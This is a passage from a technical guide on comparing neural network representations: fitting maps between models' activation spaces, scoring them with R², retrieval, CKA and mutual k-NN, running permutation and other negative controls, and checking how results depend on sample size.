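The penalty λ keeps the coefficients small, which stabilizes the estimate when there are few inputs or the coordinates are strongly correlated. In the example above, XᵀX is diagonal with entries 6 and 2. Ridge recovers the rotation exactly with λ = 0. With λ = 2, it gives [[0, 0.75], [−0.5, 0]], so the direction with less variance shrinks more. If λ is very large, W approaches XᵀY/λ, which has the same singular vectors as the Procrustes solution but gives much more weight to directions with large singular values.

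The same λ can have a strong effect in one model and a negligible effect in another, because their activations have very different scales. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the average variance per dimension within a class was about 0.01 for Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 for Gemma. The safest option is to choose λ on validation data, as Zhou and colleagues do, searching between 0.01 and 10,000. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) sets λ to 1% of the average eigenvalue of XᵀX, which at least adapts to the scale of the data.

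Ridge is a good choice when the aim is to predict B's vectors accurately and there is no reason to think that distances match. In *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, Lähner and Moeller connected the encoder of one image autoencoder to the decoder of another. With 50-dimensional representations, the reconstruction error was 0.536 for a rigid map (a rotation plus a shift) and 0.485 for an unpenalised linear map, compared with 0.476 for an intact autoencoder. For classification, Maiorca and colleagues found that the more constrained map did better. On a task with 100 image classes, accuracy was 0.71 with Procrustes and 0.62 with plain least squares, compared with 0.76 without transfer. A decoder's output depends on exactly where each vector lands, whereas a classifier's depends only on which side of a boundary it falls. The sample size may also have mattered, since Maiorca and colleagues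 used about as many anchors as dimensions, and unpenalised least squares is unstable in that range.

Reduced-rank regression minimises the same squared error but limits W to rank k, so its predictions vary along at most k directions. We fit the least-squares map W₀, take the k leading right singular vectors of the predictions XW₀ as the columns of V_k, and set W = W₀V_kV_kᵀ. In the example, k = 1 gives [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. This map predicts B's second coordinate, which accounts for 6/8 = 75% of the variance, and ignores the first. Reduced-rank regression is useful for testing the claim that models share only a subspace, and a low rank also reduces the number of coefficients to estimate.

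A common substitute is to reduce each space by principal component analysis and fit a small map between the reduced spaces. With 50 components on each side, as in an example from *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, the map has only 2,500 coefficients. But the components with the most variance in each model are not always the ones the models share, so this method can miss a shared direction that reduced-rank regression would find. It can also inflate the score. If a map predicts 90% of the variance within components that hold 60% of the total, it predicts only 54% of the variance in the full space.

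### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two models symmetrically. It looks for a direction a in A and a direction b in B such that the projections Xa and Yb have the highest possible correlation. It then looks for another pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The canonical correlations are the singular values of

(XᵀX)^(−½) XᵀY (YᵀY)^(−½).

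This is the Procrustes matrix XᵀY after rescaling both spaces to have equal variance in every direction. Both canonical correlations in the example are 1.

Applying an invertible linear map to either space leaves the CCA correlations unchanged. CCA is therefore a natural test of whether two spaces are linearly related, and it ranks the shared directions. But CCA's rescaling gives a direction with almost no variance the same importance as a major one. CCA also needs many inputs. If there are fewer inputs than dimensions, the correlations will generally all be 1, even for unrelated data. Testers usually avoid this by running CCA on only the leading principal components of each space, a method called SVCCA. Gorbett and Jana use 64 components.

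### Relative representations and latent functional maps

Relative representations use similarities to anchors as coordinates. If a₁, …, a_m are the vectors of m anchor inputs in the same model, an input with vector x becomes

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_m)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The tester computes this separately in each model with the same anchor inputs. In the Procrustes example, take the first input as an anchor. The second input has a cosine of −0.71 with it in both A and B, so that coordinate now agrees even though the original coordinates didn't.

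Rotating, reflecting or rescaling a space leaves r(x) unchanged. Shifting the space changes r(x), so it is best to centre the vectors first. Moschella and colleagues applied the method to FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word vectors that different developers had trained on different data. They used about 20,000 shared words and 300 random anchors. They looked up words' vectors from one set in the other and measured the average reciprocal rank of the correct word, which is 1 if the correct word always comes first. The average was 0 with the original coordinates, but with r(x) it was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other.

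This method needs no fitted map, and any number of models can use the same anchors. However, a probe or decoder must be trained on the relative coordinates before it can transfer. The method also cannot correct for stretching. In Maiorca and colleagues' test with 100 image classes, relative representations reached an accuracy of 0.30, compared with 0.71 for Procrustes.

Latent functional maps are useful when the tester has only a few known pairs. Fumero, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Functional Maps*, take a method from 3D shape matching and match functions on the two point clouds instead of individual points:

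1. In each space, connect every point to its k nearest neighbours to form a graph.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that measures how much a function changes between neighbouring points, and keep those with the smallest eigenvalues. These are the smoothest patterns on the graph, like the low notes of a drum.
3. For each known pair, compute the distance from that point to every other point in its own graph. This gives one function in each space, and the two should correspond. Write each function as a combination of the smooth patterns.
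4. Fit a small matrix C that turns the coefficients from one space into those from the other, with penalties that favour geometrically plausible maps.

The tester can then use C to find candidate matches for the remaining points, and use those matches to fit an ordinary linear map. Fumero and colleagues typically start from 50 or fewer anchors. The method itself produces the extra matches, so the test set should never include them as known pairs. The result also depends on the number of neighbours and eigenvectors, which the tester has to choose using validation data.

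### Four scores

For test inputs i = 1, …, n, let yᵢ be B's vector and ŷᵢ the mapped vector from A. Let ȳ be the mean of B's vectors.

- **Held-out R²** is 1 − Σᵢ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖². It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the mean, and negative for worse ones.
- **Top-1 retrieval** is the share of test inputs for which yᵢ is closer to ŷᵢ than any other candidate is, usually by cosine similarity. With N candidates, chance is 1/N.
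- **Linear CKA** is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) for centred X and Y, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals the cosine similarity between the two models' centred tables of dot products.
- **Mutual k-NN** is the average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k, where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of the k inputs nearest to i in each model.

R² depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, so a map can have a high R² and lose a concept that occupies one low-variance direction, or have a low R² and preserve it. R² can also fail to predict how useful a map is in practice. *Dead Weights, Live Signals* (2026) cites a finding by Armstrong and colleagues that R² had almost no correlation (about −0.07) with how often a transferred signal corrected a model's behaviour. In the same work, a ridge map between small Llama and Qwen models had an R² of 0.299 with the true pairs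 and a negative R², −0.243, when the pairs were scrambled.

Retrieval accuracy depends on how hard it is to tell the candidates apart, so a score means little without the pool size. Cárdenas Piepereit reports 45% to 50% accuracy for three pairs of models with 20 candidates, where chance is 5%. Zhou and colleagues got 88.7% with pools of roughly 1,000 test sentences, and 77.5% when they added the training sentences. Retrieval accuracy also doesn't measure how far the mapped vector lands from its target.

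CKA needs no fitted map and can compare spaces of any width. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses it to compare parts of a network with different numbers of features. Rotating or rescaling either space doesn't change the CKA score, but as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out, the score doesn't identify which features two models share. CKA can also saturate. In *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026), almost all the middle layers of two Pythia models had a CKA near 1.0 with each other, so the score couldn't show which layers corresponded. The paper instead bases its claim of alignment partly on a held-out ridge R² of 0.84. Ordinary CKA is also biased upwards in small samples, which a debiased version corrects.

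CKA can also fall when nothing useful has changed. Fumero and colleagues moved one class of an image classifier's vectors further away from the others. A linear classifier could still separate that class, but CKA dropped as the shift grew. Their own score, which measures how closely C preserves geometry, stayed high.

Mutual k-NN depends only on which inputs are nearest to each other, so a few huge coordinates that affect every input equally have little effect on it. But it doesn't measure longer distances, and the result depends on k and on how densely the inputs cover the space.

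### How the scores can disagree

Suppose B's vectors for four test inputs are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). One map gets the first coordinate right but flips the sign of the second. Another gets every direction right but makes each vector a tenth of the correct length. The table compares each map's output with B's vectors.

| Map | R² | Top-1 retrieval | CKA | Mutual 1-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
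| Flips the second coordinate | 0.96 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Shrinks everything tenfold | 0.19 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The flipped map has a high R² because the second coordinate holds only 1% of the variance. But only that coordinate separates the first input from the second, so the map confuses them every time. The shrunken map has a low R² even though every vector points in exactly the right direction. CKA and mutual k-NN scores are perfect in both cases because flipping a coordinate or rescaling the space doesn't change its shape. These scores can show that a good map might exist without showing whether the tester has found it.

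Real models show the same conflict between R² and retrieval. Zhou and colleagues fitted both kinds of map between their monolingual models. The Procrustes map had a mean squared error of 0.689 and retrieved the right sentence 88.7% of the time. An affine ridge map (a linear map plus a shift) had a lower error of 0.439 but retrieved the right sentence only 81.4% of the time. They suggest that the ridge map reduced its error by stretching some axes and shrinking others, which distorted the angles used for retrieval. The better map therefore depends on whether the transferred component depends on accurate positions or accurate directions.

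CKA and mutual k-NN can also disagree. If two models sort twenty inputs into the same two tight, widely separated clusters of ten but arrange the points inside each cluster at random, CKA will be close to 1, while mutual 1-NN will be only about 1/9. Cárdenas Piepereit found the opposite pattern in the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and Google's FLAN-T5, where CKA was below 0.02 and mutual k-NN was between 0.18 and 0.30. With random, untrained weights, CKA rose to about 0.81 and mutual k-NN fell to about 0.05. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the strange CKA values to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. A tester who sees such a gap should look for outliers before drawing conclusions about shared structure.

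### Why a flexible map is weaker evidence

A successful map is evidence against any difference between the two models that would have made it fail. Success with a rotation rules out large differences in the distances between representations, but success with a general linear map does not. Success with an unrestricted nonlinear map rules out very little, since such maps have aligned untrained networks with algorithms almost perfectly.

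Flexible maps can also fit the training data when the spaces are unrelated. If there are no more inputs than dimensions, and A's vectors are linearly independent, a linear map with no penalty can send them to any targets, including the vectors of the wrong inputs. A rotation generally can't do this, because it preserves the distances between points. Testing on held-out inputs exposes this overfitting.

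Held-out inputs offer less protection when all the data come from one narrow task. Suppose the tester fits a linear map on film reviews, and the only information the two models share about these reviews is whether they are positive. The best linear map will then send each positive review close to B's average representation of positive reviews, and each negative one close to the average for negative reviews. B's sentiment classifier will work almost perfectly on new reviews, even though the map has discarded everything else. A rotation can't discard directions. Gorbett and Jana fitted their maps for classification on the same training data as the target's classifier, so their high accuracy shows mainly that the source model contains the information needed for the task.

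On held-out inputs, the most flexible class of map often does no better than simpler ones. Zhou and colleagues found that a neural network with one hidden layer did slightly worse than an affine map on both squared error and retrieval. Lähner and Moeller found a much larger gap with few anchors. With 100 anchors and 50-dimensional representations, their linear map had a reconstruction error of 0.500, while their neural networks had errors between 0.673 and 0.768.

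## Running negative controls

Negative controls show what score the same analysis would give two models with nothing in common. A held-out score means little without that baseline.

### Why a raw score has no meaningful zero

CKA runs from 0 to 1, but unrelated models usually score above 0, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. For two sets of independent random vectors with d dimensions and n inputs, the expected CKA is about d/n when d is small compared with n, and it approaches 1 as d grows.

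This happens because CKA compares the two models' tables of dot products, which include each vector's dot product with itself. In a wide space, random vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular. Both tables therefore have large, similar entries on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else, so their CKA score is high.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their width can be a poor guide to the baseline. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along a model's principal components, its effective dimension is D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². The average CKA over all possible scramblings of the pairs is then

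√(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1).

With 1,024 inputs, two models with an effective dimension of 50 have a raw CKA of 0.05 by chance, and two with an effective dimension of 500 have 0.49. A raw CKA of 0.4 would be strong evidence of a shared representation space in the first case and no evidence in the second.

Mutual k-NN has a much lower baseline that doesn't depend on width. If the models are unrelated, an input's k nearest neighbours in B are a random choice from the other n − 1 inputs. Each of its neighbours in A is among them with probability k/(n − 1), which is also the expected score. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the baseline is about 0.01.

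Width also inflates the CKA of related models. Suppose a shared signal makes up half of each model's variance and independent noise makes up the rest. The true CKA is 0.25, but Gröger and colleagues prove that the score measured on a fixed number of inputs tends to 1 as the spaces get wider.

Searching over layers also inflates raw similarity scores, because many studies report only the highest-scoring layer pair. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so their raw scores can rise with size even when their representations are no more similar.

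### The permutation test

The shuffled-pair control measures the baseline directly. Gröger and colleagues turn it into a test that works with any similarity score:

1. Compute the score s with the true pairs.
2. Randomly reorder model B's inputs, so that each of A's vectors is paired with B's vector for a random input. Repeat the whole analysis and record the score.
3. Do this K times. At least 200 repetitions are advisable.
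4. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffled scores at or above s) / (K + 1).
5. Choose a significance level α, usually 0.05. Sort all K + 1 scores, including s, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up.
6. Compute the calibrated score, (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), where s_max is the highest possible score. If the result is negative, replace it with 0.

For example, with K = 200 and α = 0.05, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores. If s = 0.40 and τ = 0.25, the calibrated CKA is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20. A perfect score stays at 1, and a score at or below the threshold becomes 0.

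The formula for p adds 1 to both counts because the true pairing is one of the possible orderings. If the models are unrelated, s is equally likely to land at any rank among the K + 1 scores, so p falls to 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time. The smallest possible p is 1/(K + 1), or about 0.002 with 500 shuffles. A tester who compares many pairs of models needs a correction for multiple tests.

If the reported score is a maximum over layers, the tester has to compare it with maxima from shuffled data. In each repetition, the tester applies the same reordering to every layer of B, recomputes the scores for all layer pairs and takes the highest. Comparing the true maximum with shuffled scores from a single layer pair would ignore the advantage gained by searching. Gröger and colleagues tested this with pure noise in models of 2 to 128 layers. The maximum rose with depth, both without calibration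 and when they calibrated each layer pair separately before taking the maximum. Calibrating the maximum itself removed the effect.

For fitted maps, the tester should scramble the pairs before fitting, then choose the penalty and the layers again in every repetition. Scrambling only the test pairs takes less compute, but it doesn't account for any advantage the tester gained by using test results to choose the layer.

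The test also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Sentences from different documents are not, so the tester can either shuffle sentences only within each document or move whole documents as blocks.

### Retesting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known use of this test is on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. According to the hypothesis, networks trained with different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event, and a good enough model of either should recover the event. Huh and colleagues argue that convergence becomes more likely with scale, since fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and larger models are more likely to find the best one.

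"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" took its main evidence from Wikipedia images and their captions. It compared vision models' representations of the images with language models' representations of the captions using mutual k-NN, which measures how many nearest neighbours an item has in common across two models. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models.

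Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,024 image–caption pairs, using language models from three families and vision models from five, for a total of 204 model pairs. As in the original study, they took the maximum score over layers, but they calibrated it against maxima computed on shuffled data. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

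| Score | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

(The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.)

Calibration therefore greatly weakened the trend in CKA but barely changed the trend in mutual k-NN. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both measures, so there is still evidence of global similarity, but the evidence that it increases with capability is weaker.

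Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that depends on the exact distances between very close inputs, and found no significant agreement for most pairs of models. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

#### Structure or geometry?

Mutual k-NN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these differences with a global score that ignores exact distances. The score counts the links shared by the two models' minimum spanning trees. A model's minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every input in its representation space.

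Using the same 204 pairs and 500 shuffles, they found that tree overlap also rose with capability after calibration and was closely correlated with mutual k-NN (Spearman ρ = 0.968). They then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight when the two models disagreed about its length. A smaller tolerance makes this penalty stricter. If two models' distances differ by 10%, a shared neighbour has a weight of 0.91 at a tolerance of 1, 0.39 at 0.1 and almost zero at 0.01. Calibrated neighbour overlap fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value at these three tolerances, and tree overlap fell by similar amounts.

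Some decline was inevitable, because a stricter penalty can only lower the raw score. The trend with capability also flattened, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

Shi and colleagues dispute the global part of this conclusion. Tree overlap is mostly another measure of local agreement, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so two models that agree on nearest neighbours will automatically share many links. Nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links in their measurements. The remaining links overlapped more than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but they found no clear evidence that this overlap grew with model size.

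They also question whether the retest shows that global convergence is absent. The threshold for a maximum over layers depends mainly on the layers with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the layers that match best. For example, if a small model has a maximum CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, its calibrated score is 0.22. If a large model has a maximum of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, its calibrated score is 0.20, so calibration reverses the order of the two models.

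Something similar happened in real models. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA within four families. Calibrating the maximum CKA changed the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 for Pythia. When they compared fixed layers instead, either halfway through the models or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families.

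This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The results also depended on preprocessing. Halfway through the BLOOMZ models, both CKA and mutual k-NN rose with model size when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activations, as the original study did, but fell without clipping. The two groups also disagree about debiased CKA, which has a chance level of zero at every layer. Calibration removed its trend in the retest but changed it by at most 0.06 in the later study. This may be because the retest pooled models from different families, while the later study looked at size within each family.

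*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar representations alone don't justify the claim that models have discovered a single underlying reality. This philosophical objection would apply even if global convergence held up.

### What shuffling can't rule out

A significant permutation test rejects only the hypothesis that the two models' vectors are unrelated. A very coarse relation is enough to produce a significant result.

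Suppose a retrieval test has 20 items in ten groups of two, such as two sentences about cooking and two about football. A map that preserves only the group finds the right group for each item and then picks one of its two members at random, so it is right 50% of the time. Chance is 5%, and shuffled pairs would almost never give ten correct answers out of 20. The result is highly significant and ten times chance, but the map doesn't distinguish between the two cooking sentences.

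A restricted shuffle can distinguish a map that matches individual items from one that matches only their groups. The tester keeps each item in its group but decides at random whether to swap the group's two members. A map that matches only groups scores about 50% both before and after this shuffle, so its real score is no longer surprising. A map that matches individual items would fall from 100% to about 50%. Ten groups give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, which is enough for a useful test.

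*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success. Success rates vary with the position of the state, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher with the real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, so position alone can't explain their performance.

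The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis has the same weakness as the 20-item example. With 1,024 images, an input's ten nearest neighbours are roughly the nearest 1% of the collection, and some are only loosely related to it because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept k at 10 and added more images and captions. The mutual k-NN score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. When k grew with the collection to always cover the nearest 1%, the score stayed stable.

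Even 0.008 is thousands of times higher than chance, which is below one in a million for a collection of that size. A permutation test would still reject "no relation", although the models share fewer than one in a hundred of their nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues point out that fixing k while adding data changes what the score measures, because the ten nearest neighbours get closer to the input. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that vision and language models represent broad categories much more similarly than fine distinctions.

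Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continues in newer language models. It didn't for benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than the newer models' average did (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). The trend partly continued for two measures closer to ordinary text prediction (R² of 0.30 and 0.49).

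### Controls for specific explanations

A good score can have many uninteresting causes, and each control tests for only some of them. The table shows which of these causes a tester can rule out when the real result clearly beats the control. The exception is the last row, which is a positive control and should succeed.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | No relation at all | Any shared property, however coarse |
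| Pairs shuffled within groups | A match that depends only on the groups | Simple cues that vary within a group |
| Untrained networks | A match produced by the architecture and the inputs alone | Whether training added more than simple cues |
| Random vectors with matched mean and covariance | A result that needs only the right average and spread | A match based on coarse clusters, such as topics |
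| Random labels | A probe that succeeds by memorising words or items | Whether the probe reads the intended concept or something correlated with it |
| Surface baselines | The cues tested, such as word overlap, length or topic | Cues that the tester didn't think of |
| Near-miss distractors | A match too coarse to separate similar inputs | Which details the map uses to separate them |
| Positive controls | A failure caused by a faulty or insensitive test | Whether the real correspondence is harder to find than the known one |

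#### Untrained networks and matched random vectors

The first control is to give both models fresh random weights and repeat the analysis on the same inputs. Untrained language models still receive the same words in the same order, and their random layers pass on some of that information, so a map between them may work by using text length or repeated words. If the trained models do no better, the result is not evidence that they learned the shared structure. Untrained networks sometimes score even higher than trained ones.

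The tester should calibrate the untrained comparison too. Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to pairs of unrelated random networks and found that raw CKA rose with width while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. Without calibration, a high score for untrained networks could come from width alone.

The tester makes matched random vectors by drawing them from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors. This removes more structure than shuffling does, because a shuffled vector is still a real activation from another input. The control is most useful when the tester feeds mapped vectors into another model, since random vectors with matching statistics may have the same effect as real ones.

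#### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe reads information from a representation or learns the task by itself. A part-of-speech probe, for example, could recognise the word "walk" and memorise that it is usually a verb. Their control task assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar can't help with this task, so a probe can learn it only by memorising words.

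Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. Selectivity can also distinguish representations that give similar accuracy. For example, one layer of the language model ELMo gave about the same accuracy as a random representation but much higher selectivity.

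A tester can also use random word labels as a control for transfer. If probes for these labels transfer from A to B almost as well as a probe for the real concept, the map may be carrying over the identity of each word. The concept probe's success is then weak evidence that the two models represent the concept in the same way.

The control has two weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task doesn't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, and the best strategy for an unseen word is to guess the most common label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on both the probe's ability to memorise and how easily it can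 identify each word from the representation. Selectivity is safest to compare between probes that use the same representation.

#### Surface baselines

A surface baseline replaces model A's vectors with simple features of the text. Suppose a map from A's vectors predicts B's vectors with a held-out R² of 0.45. The tester can fit a second map using only each text's length and topic label. If that map reaches 0.40, length and topic could account for most of the first map's success, leaving only 0.05 to be explained by something else.

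Word overlap is a useless baseline for retrieval when both models read identical texts, because the words in each text usually identify the right match and the score is close to 100%. The tester can instead compare the mutual k-NN between B and simple word counts with the mutual k-NN between B and A. Word overlap is a fair baseline for retrieval when the two models read different versions of each text, such as paraphrases.

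Whether a surface cue such as topic counts as a flaw depends on the claim. Topic is a real property of a text, so two models that both represent it have something in common. But someone who wants to transfer a deception probe between models needs evidence that the map preserves more than topic.

#### Near-miss distractors

In a near-miss test, the wrong candidates closely resemble the right one. They might be sentences of the same length on the same topic, or copies of the right sentence with one fact changed. In the 20-item example, the tester would use only the two members of a group as candidates. Chance is then 50%, and a map that captures only group membership would also score 50%. For a probe that detects harmful requests, the near misses could be Tsatsos's harmless prompts with alarming words.

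A failure on near misses is harder to interpret when the two models take different kinds of input. In a large collection, a vision model might place a photograph of a car next to another car in the same pose, while a language model places the photograph's caption next to another caption about the same make of car. Both placements are reasonable, but mutual k-NN counts them as a disagreement. Koepke and colleagues also found that the mutual k-NN score fell when they added several captions for each image or several images for each caption. Some of the disagreement can therefore come from how the dataset pairs its items.

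#### Positive controls

A low score is only informative if the test would have detected a real match. The simplest check is to create a second "model" by rotating model A's vectors and adding noise, then run the full analysis on the pair. Raising the noise until the test fails shows how weak a match it can detect. Gröger and colleagues did something similar by planting a shared signal in random data. Their test detected the signal more often as it got stronger, while the test's false-positive rate stayed at or below 5%.

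Pairs of real models that should match are a more realistic check, and their scores give a practical ceiling. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs processing the same kind of input kept a mutual k-NN score between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of 1 million and 15 million items, so adding data did not inevitably cause the collapse between vision and language. On another set of images with long captions, vision–language pairs reached 83% to 92% of the ceiling for vision models on CKA, but only 51% to 58% on a score that compares the ranking of all the distances.

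Shi and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds, an even closer match. As they increased the number of inputs from 256 to 16,384, the copies' mutual k-NN scores hardly changed, while the median score for vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

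## Checking how the result depends on sample size

Two sample sizes affect an alignment score. The number of pairs used to fit the map affects how much the map overfits, and the number of items used to test it affects how noisy the score is and, for retrieval and neighbour scores, how hard the test is. It's best to vary both, because you can't distinguish these effects from real agreement between the models if you try only one value of each.

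### Fitting unrelated data

Fitting a linear map from model A to model B means running a separate regression for each of B's coordinates. If A has d dimensions and there are n pairs of vectors, each regression has d coefficients and n equations. When n is no larger than d, a map fitted without a penalty can therefore fit the data perfectly, even if the pairs are shuffled so that the two vectors in each come from different inputs. With 500 dimensions and 400 shuffled pairs, the in-sample R² is 1.

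Having more pairs than dimensions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For each of B's coordinates, the regression target is a vector in n-dimensional space, with one value per input. A linear map from d predictors can only produce predictions in a d-dimensional subspace, and least squares picks the one nearest the target. The in-sample R² is the fraction of the target's squared length that lies in this subspace. After shuffling, the target points in a random direction relative to the subspace, so this fraction averages d/n. With 500 predictors, it is about 0.5 for 1,000 shuffled pairs and still 0.1 for 5,000.

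### What happens on new inputs

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives formulas for the error on new inputs when the predictors are Gaussian and vary equally in every direction. Let s be the share of B's variance that the best possible linear map could predict. The formulas then imply a held-out R² of about

- s·n/d − (1 − s)·n/(d − n) when n is less than d
- s − (1 − s)·d/(n − d) when n is greater than d.

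In both cases, the first term is the signal the map captures, and the second is how much fitting noise worsens the result. The table gives values for a synthetic pair of models with d = 500 and s = 0.8. The ridge column uses the standard large-sample formula for the best possible penalty.

| Pairs | In-sample R², no penalty | Held-out R², no penalty | Held-out R², best ridge penalty | Held-out R², shuffled pairs, no penalty |
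|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.25 |
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.29 | −1.00 |
| 400 | 1.00 | −0.16 | 0.42 | −4.00 |
| 600 | 0.97 | −0.20 | 0.54 | −5.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 | −1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.74 | −0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.79 | −0.05 |

Without a penalty, going from 250 pairs to 400 makes the map worse. When pairs are scarce, many maps fit the training data perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest coefficients. When the number of pairs n equals the dimension d, only one map fits perfectly, and it needs very large coefficients to reproduce all the noise. The formulas give an infinite error at that point. Adding more pairs then averages the noise out. A tester who used about as many pairs as dimensions could wrongly conclude that the two spaces have nothing in common.

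A ridge penalty prevents this, and the best penalty removes the dip in the table completely. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) studies this remedy ("double descent" is the name for error that falls, rises and falls again). But adding a penalty doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, found that 14.3% of its curves got worse with more data or had some other irregular shape, and a ridge classifier was among the methods whose error peaked. According to *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022), the peak often lies somewhat above d, and a second peak can appear where the number of training items matches the number of parameters.

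With shuffled pairs, the best penalty shrinks the map to zero, so the held-out R² is about 0. A strongly negative shuffled score, such as the −0.243 in *Dead Weights, Live Signals*, therefore means that the map overfitted. It doesn't make the real score stronger evidence than a shuffled score of 0 would.

### How many pairs are enough

Without noise, each pair fixes what the map does to one direction, so d linearly independent pairs determine a linear map completely. If the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace, k pairs that span it are enough. The map is then undetermined in the other directions, but data in the subspace have no component there. Gupta and colleagues prove versions of both results for image–text models.

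Showing that the map is a rotation takes more inputs than finding the map. The proof relies on every vector having length one, and needs enough vectors to rule out stretching in any combination of directions. In a space with d dimensions, that means at least d(d + 1)/2 vectors, or 131,328 when d is 512, although they don't all have to be anchors.

With noise, d pairs are far too few. In the equal-variance formula with s = 0.8, an unpenalised map comes within 0.01 of its limit only when n reaches about 21 times d. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 86,000 pairs. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a ridge map usually needs fewer pairs, but the tester has to measure how many.

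The same formula is useful for interpreting the high retrieval scores in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*. If the activations had varied equally in every direction, maps fitted on 128 inputs in 2,048 dimensions could have captured at most 128/2,048, or about 6%, of the variance.

### Drawing a saturation curve

A saturation curve plots held-out performance against the number of pairs. The following procedure draws on the advice of Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, with additions for alignment maps:

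1. Set aside a test set, split by document, and keep it the same throughout.
2. Choose values of n on a logarithmic scale, from well below d to at least ten times d, with a few close to d.
3. Put the training documents in random order and take nested subsets, so that each subset contains the previous one. Changes along the curve then come from the added pairs and not from a fresh draw.
4. At each n, choose the penalty by cross-validation within the subset, then fit the map and score it. The best penalty can depend strongly on n, so a penalty tuned once will distort the curve.
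5. Repeat with new random orders, and plot the average and the spread.
6. Repeat everything with shuffled pairs, including the choice of penalty.
7. Add the native ceiling, which is the score of a probe trained on B and tested on B's own vectors for the same test items.

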